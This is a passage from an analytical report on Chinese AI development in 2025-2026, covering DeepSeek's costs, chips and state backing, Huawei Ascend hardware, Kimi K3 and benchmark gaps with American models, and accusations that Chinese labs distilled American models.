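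They said plainly that the figure left out their earlier research and experiments, so it excludes failed runs, smaller trial models, data collection and researchers' pay. It also uses an assumed rent for the hardware instead of the purchase price. At roughly $30,000 each, 2,048 such chips would cost about $60 million, before buildings and networking. And if DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models, as American companies allege, those companies bore some of the real cost.

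The company's total stock of chips gives a better sense of its budget. In late 2024 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, guessed that DeepSeek could use more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H800. In January 2025 the firm estimated that the company's servers cost about $1.6 billion. In May 2026 Liang told investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 "H" chips, far fewer than Patel had guessed, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-Character Fundraising Transcript: Best Lines").

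The two estimates are closer than they look. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 20,000 of the chips were H100s and H800s and that most of the others were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's processing speed, so 30,000 of them would add the equivalent of only 4,500 H100s.

Renting 20,000 chips for a year at DeepSeek's own price of $2 an hour would cost about $350 million. The final V3 run would occupy them for less than six days. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat that run with a known method, but a newcomer could not have built V3 for that amount.

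### How the models save computing power

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It does this through a design called a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks the eight that look most suitable for each token. One more expert handles every token. As a result, V3 needs about an eighteenth of the calculation that a "dense" model of the same size would need, since a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The drawback is that all 671 billion parameters must still be held in memory, spread over many chips that constantly exchange data.

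Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it, is the other large use of computing power. Normally, a model writing the next word after a 98,000-token document looks back at all 98,000 tokens. DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced in an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025, first scores the earlier tokens with a quick, rough comparison. It then runs the full calculation on only the 2,048 with the highest scores, or about one in 48. The overall saving is smaller than that because the quick comparison still covers every token, and it is also small for short texts, which have fewer tokens to skip. An older technique, multi-head latent attention, compresses what the model stores about earlier text to between 5% and 13% of the usual memory.

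These methods make models cheaper both to train and to use, so they are not evidence that DeepSeek cares more about one than the other. American laboratories also use mixtures of experts.

The details of V3 show a company working around export controls. Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to other chips so that it could sell the H800 in China. DeepSeek's engineers responded by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced the traffic between servers. A company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this.

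Liang's explanation also suggests that DeepSeek is short of computing power. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much of it as the best foreign ones, because weaker model designs doubled the requirement and learning less from each piece of data doubled it again. By 2026 he was saying that the cheaper each calculation became, the larger the model DeepSeek could train, whereas big companies could simply add resources. He believes that larger models will work better and that only a shortage of chips limits the size of DeepSeek's. But the staff cheered when DeepSeek cut V4's price by three quarters, and Liang says that the purpose of all their work is to let everyone use good models cheaply.

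DeepSeek seems to pursue efficiency more as a way to reach AGI with too few chips than as a substitute for AGI, although cheap deployment is a welcome result. How DeepSeek spends its new money will be better evidence. If it gets many more chips and trains much larger models, a shortage of chips was holding it back. If it keeps its models about the same size and cuts prices again, it cares more about deployment than Liang's account suggests.

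### The state takes an interest

On 20 January 2025, the day R1 appeared, Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting about the government's plans for the year. Liang looked conspicuously young among the academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile on Fidelity's website. Four weeks later he was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi.

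Neither meeting led to a visible commitment to AGI. In his later work report, the premier promised wide application of large AI models, along with phones and computers that use AI. Hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD got the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi. ChinaTalk's Skeptic also recalled that then-Premier Li Keqiang courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, years before regulators turned on the company.

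The government became more protective of DeepSeek. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. Officials in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders. These restrictions show that DeepSeek mattered to Beijing, but not that Beijing shared its goal of general AI. A government that feared losing valuable engineers and secrets to foreigners would do the same whatever it wanted the engineers to build.

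State money came later. Liang told investors in May 2026, "The government won't give me a single cent." ChinaTalk read this as a promise to manage money carefully, because no one would rescue the company if it failed. His statement was barely true even of the first round, in which a national AI investment fund put in 1 billion yuan, or 2%.

The second round closed in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined the round. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) ("Details of DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Revealed"), a Chinese summary of that report. Their share comes to roughly 28 billion yuan, or $4.3 billion. Company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026)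 list China Mobile and China Telecom as investors. Both are state-owned telecom operators that also run data centres.

This is stronger evidence of official support than a handshake from Xi, but it is still ambiguous. The state investors bought shares alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and a stake in a famous company could be a sound investment for a telecoms operator. They also did not buy control. In July DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of about 480 billion yuan, not counting the new money. At that price the state's contribution would buy about 5% of the company.

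### Training and serving on Huawei chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities had also encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for serving users. The failure helped delay R2's release, which had been planned for May.

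The company never confirmed this account, which rests on unnamed sources, but later evidence fits it. In June 2026, Feng wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026) that Chinese chips had succeeded at serving models but were still struggling with the far more complex work of training. The "leap" in the title refers to refining an existing model.

Training is harder on hardware than serving users is, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. After each batch of text they combine their results to update the same parameters, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. As an illustration, if each chip failed on average once in 50,000 hours, a cluster of 2,048 would have a failure about once a day. A group of 16 chips serving users would have one about every four months, and the operator could then send its traffic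 to another group.

By late 2026 Huawei's chips were good enough to run models for users. DeepSeek announced on 1 December that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, and it released the software that makes this possible. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests in a two-hour sample averaged about 98,000 tokens, and the model typically began answering after 277 milliseconds, then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user.

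Those responses are fast, but the results need some qualification. DeepSeek chose the sample itself. Most of the input was text the system had already processed and stored, so the chips did not process 98,000 new tokens in a quarter of a second. The company did not disclose what share of its traffic runs on Huawei hardware, how many chips it needs or what they cost to run. The same software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Above all, the announcement was about serving models to users, so it does not show that DeepSeek has solved the training problems of 2025.

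Chinese chips can train large models, though. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on them and released it in June 2026. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) predicted in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek would mainly use Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. They think each company supplies what the other lacks, since Huawei has no leading laboratory to show that its chips work and DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere. They also mention pressure from inside and outside DeepSeek to build an entirely Chinese system.

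It is hard to tell how far DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is voluntary. A person close to the company told 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) ("DeepSeek Goes Straight to the Core") that working with Chinese chips was one of DeepSeek's priorities for the year. Liang told investors that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. He said those companies needed them more because DeepSeek could obtain some "noncompliant" chips, presumably foreign ones that the rules forbid, and that DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips mainly to support the domestic industry.

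If that is true, DeepSeek is spending engineers' time on a national goal, which may slow its research in the short run. A laboratory that cared only about reaching AGI first would do this only if it expected to lose its supply of foreign chips. That expectation is reasonable, given American export controls and Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports.

### What a founder's words are worth

Other Chinese executives have been much less interested in AGI. Baidu's Robin Li said in May 2024 that it was more than ten years away. In April 2025, after Baidu had added DeepSeek's model to its search engine, he complained that the model handled only text and was slower and more expensive than other Chinese models.

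Li has as much of an interest in being sceptical as Liang has in being enthusiastic. Baidu sells search advertising, cloud services and applications, so it benefits if customers think today's models are good enough. Alibaba also sells cloud services, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's ultimate goal. Wu argues that wages make up half of the world's economy, so a machine able to do most human work would create the largest industry of all. Alibaba benefits if this argument persuades customers to buy more of its cloud services.

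Even executives who want AGI may not expect China to lead. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* covers AGI-Next, a January summit where leaders from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke. Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and thought that was optimistic.

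Liang's statements deserve more weight than most because they have been consistent and acting on them has been costly. Liang told private investors much the same thing that a journalist had heard two years earlier, and has turned down revenue and invested about 20 billion yuan. The statements are good evidence that at least one leading Chinese laboratory is trying to build AGI, contrary to the claim that nobody in China is.

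These facts about DeepSeek are much weaker evidence about the country. Its 20,000 chips are about 2% of the estimated number China added in 2024 alone, although many of those were less powerful. The state did not found the company, paid for almost none of its early work and, as far as outsiders know, has not ordered other companies to give it chips. Huawei's allocation of chips is slight evidence against a state-led race, since larger shares went to Alibaba and ByteDance, which have shopping and video services to run. The evidence is only slight because both companies also train advanced models.

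The October funding round makes the state's position less certain than it was a year ago. If the new shareholders bring DeepSeek a large supply of chips that other companies also wanted, that would suggest the state has come to partly share the founder's ambition. If the state ordered DeepSeek to stop publishing its best models, that would be stronger evidence, because it would sacrifice the models' popularity abroad.

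## Kimi K3 and the large model releases of 2026

Liang Wenfeng believes that only a shortage of chips keeps DeepSeek from building much larger models. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a young Beijing company, announced Kimi K3, which has four times as many parameters as DeepSeek's V3. It came close enough to the best American models to revive talk that China had caught up. In July it was three points behind the leader on a popular index, but by early December the best Chinese model was 18 points behind. The gap widened partly because American models improved, but more because the tests changed.

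### What Moonshot built

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like V3. For each token, it uses 16 of its 896 experts, or 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone can download K3, but Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips, which few people own.

Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 did best at coding and using software tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks carried out by typing commands, the three models effectively tied, with scores between 88.0 and 88.8.

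Moonshot chose the tests, and scaling01 points out that they included no cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than an OpenAI model that was seven months old. Some American scores may also be too low. On one long programming test, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Fable 5 switched to a fallback mode on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* says this may have hurt Fable 5's result.

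Independent tests were still favourable. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines about ten tests into an "Intelligence Index". In July, K3 scored within three points of Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, on this index and cost $0.94 per task, against $2.75 for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI's best model, Sol, scored within one point of Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, so K3 was much cheaper than Fable 5 but only slightly cheaper than Sol.

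### How large the training runs were

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six calculations per active parameter for each training token. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the previous generation, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 trillion trillion calculations. Moonshot's launch announcement and model card for K3 don't give a token count. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, its training would have taken about 10 trillion trillion calculations, and with 40 trillion tokens it would have taken about 25 trillion trillion.

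| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Calculations (trillion trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 21 |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 500 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu, February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 |
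| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 104 billion | Assumed 15.5 to 40 trillion | 10 to 25 |

The figures for the two American models are estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Grok 4 came out a year before K3 and probably used 20 to 50 times as much computing power. The estimate for K3 leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Even if including this stage doubled K3's total, Grok 4's would be at least ten times as large.

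The newest American models are probably larger than Grok 4, but their makers don't publish the details. A commenter on *On Kimi K3*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, guesses from Anthropic's prices that Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion. To get the most from a fixed amount of computing power, developers increase training data in proportion to parameters, so a model with six times the parameters would take about 36 times the calculations to train. These guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but they suggest a gap as wide as the one with Grok 4.

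K3's final training run was also fairly cheap. DeepSeek needed 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3. At the same efficiency, K3 would need 8 million to 21 million, which would cost $16 million to $42 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A company with 20,000 chips, about DeepSeek's stock, could finish the run in two and a half to six weeks. A well-funded start-up can manage that by itself, so K3 is not evidence that the state has concentrated the country's chips in one place.

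### A race that nobody ordered

K3 was one of many releases in 2026. In February Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, released GLM-5. It scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index and overtook Moonshot's K2.5, at 47, as the highest-scoring open-weight model, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. In April Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi released models within a week of each other. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Moonshot's K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro 54 each and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 52. Zhipu regained the lead in June with GLM-5.2 and lost it to K3 a month later. By December the highest-scoring Chinese model was MiniMax-M4, from a Shanghai company whose previous model, M3, had been seven points behind GLM-5.2.

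The lead among Chinese laboratories changed hands at least five times in a year. Competition for customers would produce this pattern even without a national race for the frontier. Suppose two laboratories share a market worth 200 million yuan, and a larger model costs 40 million to train. If neither trains one, each earns 100 million. If only one does, it makes 160 million in sales and keeps 120 million after training costs, while the other earns 40 million. If both do, they split the market equally and keep 60 million each. Each laboratory earns more by training the larger model whatever its rival does, so both train it and each keeps 60 million instead of 100 million.

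This is the same prisoner's dilemma that supporters of an American race to AGI describe between countries. Here the players are companies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, and they face the dilemma whether or not any of them believes in AGI.

Dozens of companies compete in China's AI market. Gul writes that they compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals, and that Xiaomi's models reached nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of the first release. In November the research team of BOSS Zhipin, a job-search platform, released a 33-billion-parameter model. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that its score matched that of Qwen3.8 27B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies.

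Company accounts show why a good ranking matters. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. Zhipu's prospectus reports revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and research spending of about 1.6 billion yuan, more than eight times as much. MiniMax took in $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $180 million on research. Neither company could pay for its next model from sales, so each had to keep persuading investors that it was among the leaders.

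The listings also let outsiders check how much of a laboratory's budget goes into the models it releases. Epoch AI compared the two companies' spending on computing power with the estimated cost of training the models they released about three months later. Nobody can do this for Moonshot, because it has not had to publish such accounts. Its sales appear to follow its releases. In early March, a month after K2.5 came out, its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers offered to prepay to secure computing power.

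Competition has a less clear effect on prices. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) found that it cost about the same per token. But it used 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1, so each task cost more. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, more than three times Zhipu's $4.40 for GLM-5.2. By December, GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and scored 15 points lower. The firms with the largest Chinese models seem to be moving away from the price war and competing on quality.

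As far as outsiders know, officials did not start this contest, and in February the market regulator tried to restrain the giveaways that were part of it. Two days after K3's launch, the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted the model as a local success, but a city would do that whether or not it had helped.

### Why they publish the weights

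Moonshot released K3's weights in late July, giving rivals a free copy of its most expensive product. Part of its business plan is in the licence. K2's licence only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. K3's goes further by requiring big companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on the day the weights came out. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* puts the threshold at $20 million in annual revenue, which almost every cloud platform exceeds.

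K3 is therefore free to study, modify and run privately, while any large cloud company that resells it has to negotiate with Moonshot. This suits Moonshot because it is short of chips. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that the company had to stop accepting new subscribers after the launch because it lacked computing power. Cloud companies abroad have chips that Moonshot can't buy, and under the licence Moonshot can earn money when they use those chips to run K3.

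Open weights also attract developers, who build on a model and then find it inconvenient to switch. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the USCC. But open releases also spread each company's methods to its competitors. GLM-5, for example, uses the sparse attention that DeepSeek had published a few months earlier. This helps explain why no Chinese laboratory stays ahead for long, and why one that loses the lead can regain it within weeks.

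Popular models also help Chinese diplomats. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to set global rules would gain little support without them. K3 appeared the day before Xi opened the World AI Conference, where China launched an international organisation for AI cooperation with 29 founding members. The timing is weak evidence of coordination, because companies everywhere time their announcements for big conferences.

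Beijing may be having doubts about openness. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. A ban would deprive the companies of users abroad and undercut China's diplomacy. If officials imposed one anyway, they would be treating the models as strategic assets, as a government in a race might, although they could also impose a ban because they feared misuse.

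### AI that helps to build AI

If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow, so it matters whether Chinese laboratories are trying to use AI this way. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation. A kernel is a small program that makes a chip do one kind of calculation, and faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. In Moonshot's own trials, K3 had up to 24 hours for four optimisation tasks and did about as well as Fable 5.

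This helps a company with too few chips, but it covers a small part of the researchers' work. If kernel work took up 10% of their time, automating all of it would let them do about 11% more research, but it would not help them choose which experiments to run.

In March 2026, MiniMax made the broader claim that its M2.7 model had participated in its own development, and estimated that the model could handle 30% to 50% of a research team's workflow. At the AGI-Next summit in January, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads Tencent's AI work, said that this kind of self-improvement had already begun and would probably be gradual. He gave an American example, saying that Anthropic's coding tool had written about 95% of its own code.

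These remarks show that self-improvement is an ordinary topic in Chinese laboratories. They are weaker evidence of how much of it is happening, because a company that sells coding models benefits from boasting that it uses them. American companies appear to be ahead here as well. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese Models All Drop Out of the Top Ten: Has the Gap Widened Again?") reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models has risen from under 1% to 26%. No Chinese laboratory has published comparable figures over time, which would be the best evidence on whether their research is speeding up.

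### Three per cent behind, or nine months?

By one widely quoted measure, Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones by the autumn. Bloomberg Intelligence found that they had trailed by 10% to 15% on average over the previous year, then by 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3% in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, and quotes Stanford's AI Index, which had already put the gap at 2.7% in March.

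A percentage gap between scores can be misleading. If one model scores 95 out of 100 and another scores 92, the second score is about 3% lower, but the second model makes 60% more errors (eight instead of five). That is a large difference for a customer who has to find and fix the mistakes.

The percentage gap can also shrink while China stays just as far behind in time, because scores on most tests rise quickly in the middle of the range and slowly near the top. Suppose the Chinese score is always what the American score was six months earlier. When the American model reaches 50, the Chinese one might be at 27. If both then improve along the usual S-shaped curve, the Chinese model will be at about 87 when the American one reaches 95, and at about 97 when it reaches 99. The gap falls from 23 points to 8 and then to 2, while the lag remains six months.

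The measured gap is larger on harder tests. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with tougher tests and 60% of the weight on private questions or answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* ("Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 Goes Live"; 杨, 2026) reports that V4.1 Flash, the model that had prompted the 3% figure, scored 32 in an October update. That is 45% below the 58 scored by the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

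| Date in 2026 | Leading Chinese model on the index | Leading American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GLM-5 (50) | Claude Opus 4.6 (53) | 3 |
| April | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro (54) | GPT-5.5 (60) | 6 |
| July | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 3 |
| 27 October, new tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | 12 |
| 8 December | MiniMax-M4 (47) | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | 18 |

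Of the increase in the gap since early October, nine points came from the new tests and the last six from new models. In about six weeks, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Huxiu notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then held all of the top ten places, with MiniMax-M4 in twelfth. The 18-point gap is about as misleading as the 3% figure if it is read as a sudden collapse.

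Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, even for a single model. K2.6 fell from 54 in April to 43 in June because Artificial Analysis had revised the tests. GLM-5.2 fell from 51 in June to 34 on a later version, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a score of 64.9 for Fable 5 in June. Fable 5.2 scored 65 in December, but it was tested on much harder questions.

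The gap could be wider on the new tests because models score further below the maximum on them, and because their private questions make it harder for laboratories to train for them. Private questions can't be the whole explanation, since V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, better than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. FrontierCode 2.0 is a private test in which a project's maintainers judge whether they would accept a model's code.

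The gap also depends on the type of work. A June 2026 analysis on Huxiu, based mostly on users' experience, found that Chinese models were close to American ones on short tasks, documents and conversation in Chinese. They were much less reliable on jobs that lasted hours, where they lost track of information or misused tools. The analysis estimated that they would need another one to two years to catch up on long programming tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of realistic tax work, is an extreme case. The best American model met the standard on 10.8% of attempts, the best Chinese one on 1.6%, and K3 on none. Most models, including some Western ones, do badly on this test, so small differences in skill can produce large ratios between scores.

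### Counting in months

Time is a better unit for judging a race because it doesn't depend on how close scores are to a test's maximum. Epoch AI builds an index by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together from all available results, so a harder test doesn't make a model look worse. On this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been seven months behind the frontier on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

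Estimates of how far K3 trails American models range from about one month to six. Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put it less than two months behind the American models with similar scores. Early results on Epoch's index put the gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. *On Kimi K3* estimates a gap of at least four months, with a best guess of six, and predicts that K3 will do worse in practice than on tests. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua told China Daily that China was two to three months behind, or roughly one generation of models.

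The lag varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would be longer than the average since 2023 but well within the historical range.

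These lags all measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Someone worried about losing a race may care more about how long China will need to reach today's American level, which will be longer than the backward-looking lag if the leader is speeding up. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, although K3 was only about five months behind by the backward-looking measure. In the same article, scaling01 extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones there in late 2027. The results since October make that look much less likely.

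Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and almost five months before K3 appeared, yet K3 was still clearly weaker. Comparing only publicly available models would have understated this lead, because the public could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out in June. Chinese laboratories also use models before releasing them, as Moonshot did with K3, so the hidden lead is smaller than it first appears. But scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the true gap.

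Each month of lag also represents a larger gap in ability than it used to. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close. Yet Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, have been 8 points behind on average but only four months behind. The 8-point and four-month figures can both be right if the frontier has recently been rising at about 24 points a year. China would then be fewer months behind than before but just as far behind in ability.

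### What a steady lag means

The best estimate is that Chinese models were roughly four to nine months behind the frontier in late 2026, and probably closer to nine by December. The gap has been about that size since 2023. That stability is impressive because the frontier has moved a long way, so Chinese companies have had to improve about as fast as American ones.

The lag in computing power is far longer. K3 probably used about as much computing power as GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than three years earlier, yet K3 is a much better model. Better methods explain much of the difference, but American companies have those too, along with many times the computing power. Something else must be keeping the lag in ability down to months. The obvious candidate is following the American companies, since a laboratory that knows an approach works can skip the failed experiments. American officials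 allege a more direct form of help. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the White House science adviser said in July that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5.

Moonshot's choices are better evidence of whether it wants to lead than its steady lag behind the frontier. A company content to follow would stay a few months behind at low cost, but a company trying as hard as it could to reach the frontier with a small fraction of its rivals' chips might end up in the same position. Moonshot was so short of computing power that it had to turn away customers, yet it built the largest open-weight model in the world, which is expensive to run. A company interested mainly in cheap deployment would have built something smaller. Moonshot gave up some of its ability to serve users for a more capable model, which is racing in the strict sense.

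Moonshot's nearest competitors are Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, and it can beat them without passing Anthropic. The simplest account of 2026 is that Chinese laboratories are racing one another while following the American ones. The year's releases are good evidence about the companies but very little evidence about the central government, which doesn't appear to have chosen the models, set the schedule or supplied most of the money.

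If a Chinese laboratory were the first to achieve an important capability, such as continual learning, that would be hard to explain as following. If the lag grew well beyond nine months once American companies made their models harder to copy, that would suggest Chinese progress had depended on following. If the lag stayed the same, Chinese laboratories would have shown that they can keep pace by themselves.

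## The accusations that Chinese labs copied American models

Chinese labs are only months behind American ones despite having far fewer chips. American officials attribute this to Chinese labs training their models on the answers of American models. In under two years, this charge grew from remarks about DeepSeek into a formal accusation by three US security agencies against six companies. Some copying almost certainly took place, but it is much harder to establish how much it helped or what it reveals about China's aims.

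### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger "teacher" model, discards the poor answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce the rest. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in 2015, while working at Google. They wanted to compress large models into smaller ones that were practical for everyday use.

In their version the developer can see the teacher's probabilities. Before writing each word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. If the teacher gives word v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), the student's loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

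L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

added up over the whole vocabulary, and then over every position in the answer. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Hinton and his colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities, so that the student would learn more from the unlikely words.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The loss is 0.60, and a perfect match would lower it to 0.38. The student learns that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

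A developer who can see only the teacher's text gets the word "Canberra" and nothing else. Training then works as it does on any other text, with the loss

L = −Σ log q(yₜ)

where yₜ is the word at position t in the teacher's answer, and q(yₜ) is the probability that the student gives it after reading the prompt and the answer so far. In the example the loss is 0.51. If the developer asked the question thousands of times, the teacher would occasionally answer "Sydney", and the average loss would come to 0.60 again. So text alone can teach the same lesson, but it takes many more answers. The accusations against Chinese companies are mostly about this simpler case, because commercial AI services usually return text and few or no probabilities.

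*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours stronger countermeasures, lists other jobs a teacher model can do: inventing practice tasks, cleaning training data and grading the student's work. Grading differs from imitation because the teacher only judges solutions that the student finds by trial and error. The student can therefore learn solutions that the teacher would not have written.

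Distillation transfers some of a model's behaviour but does not reveal its design. It is easily confused with other ways of learning from a rival. A published paper explains a method, but readers still have to train a model themselves. Someone who has a model's weights has the whole model and can see all its probabilities, whether they downloaded an open-weight model with its owner's permission or stole the weights of a closed one.

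OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, so the companies' main complaint is that Chinese labs broke those terms. A Chinese specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) thinks American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

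### OpenAI and Anthropic make their cases

OpenAI's dispute with DeepSeek is the oldest of these cases. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. When R1 came out in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House of Representatives in a letter that DeepSeek was still trying to do so. Reports of the letter give no figures for the amount of data involved.

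DeepSeek had answered part of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company wrote that it had not deliberately used answers from OpenAI's models in the final stage of V3's basic training. It acknowledged that some of the web pages it had collected contained many such answers, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. This explanation is plausible, because such text was common online by 2024, but it doesn't cover everything DeepSeek has trained since.

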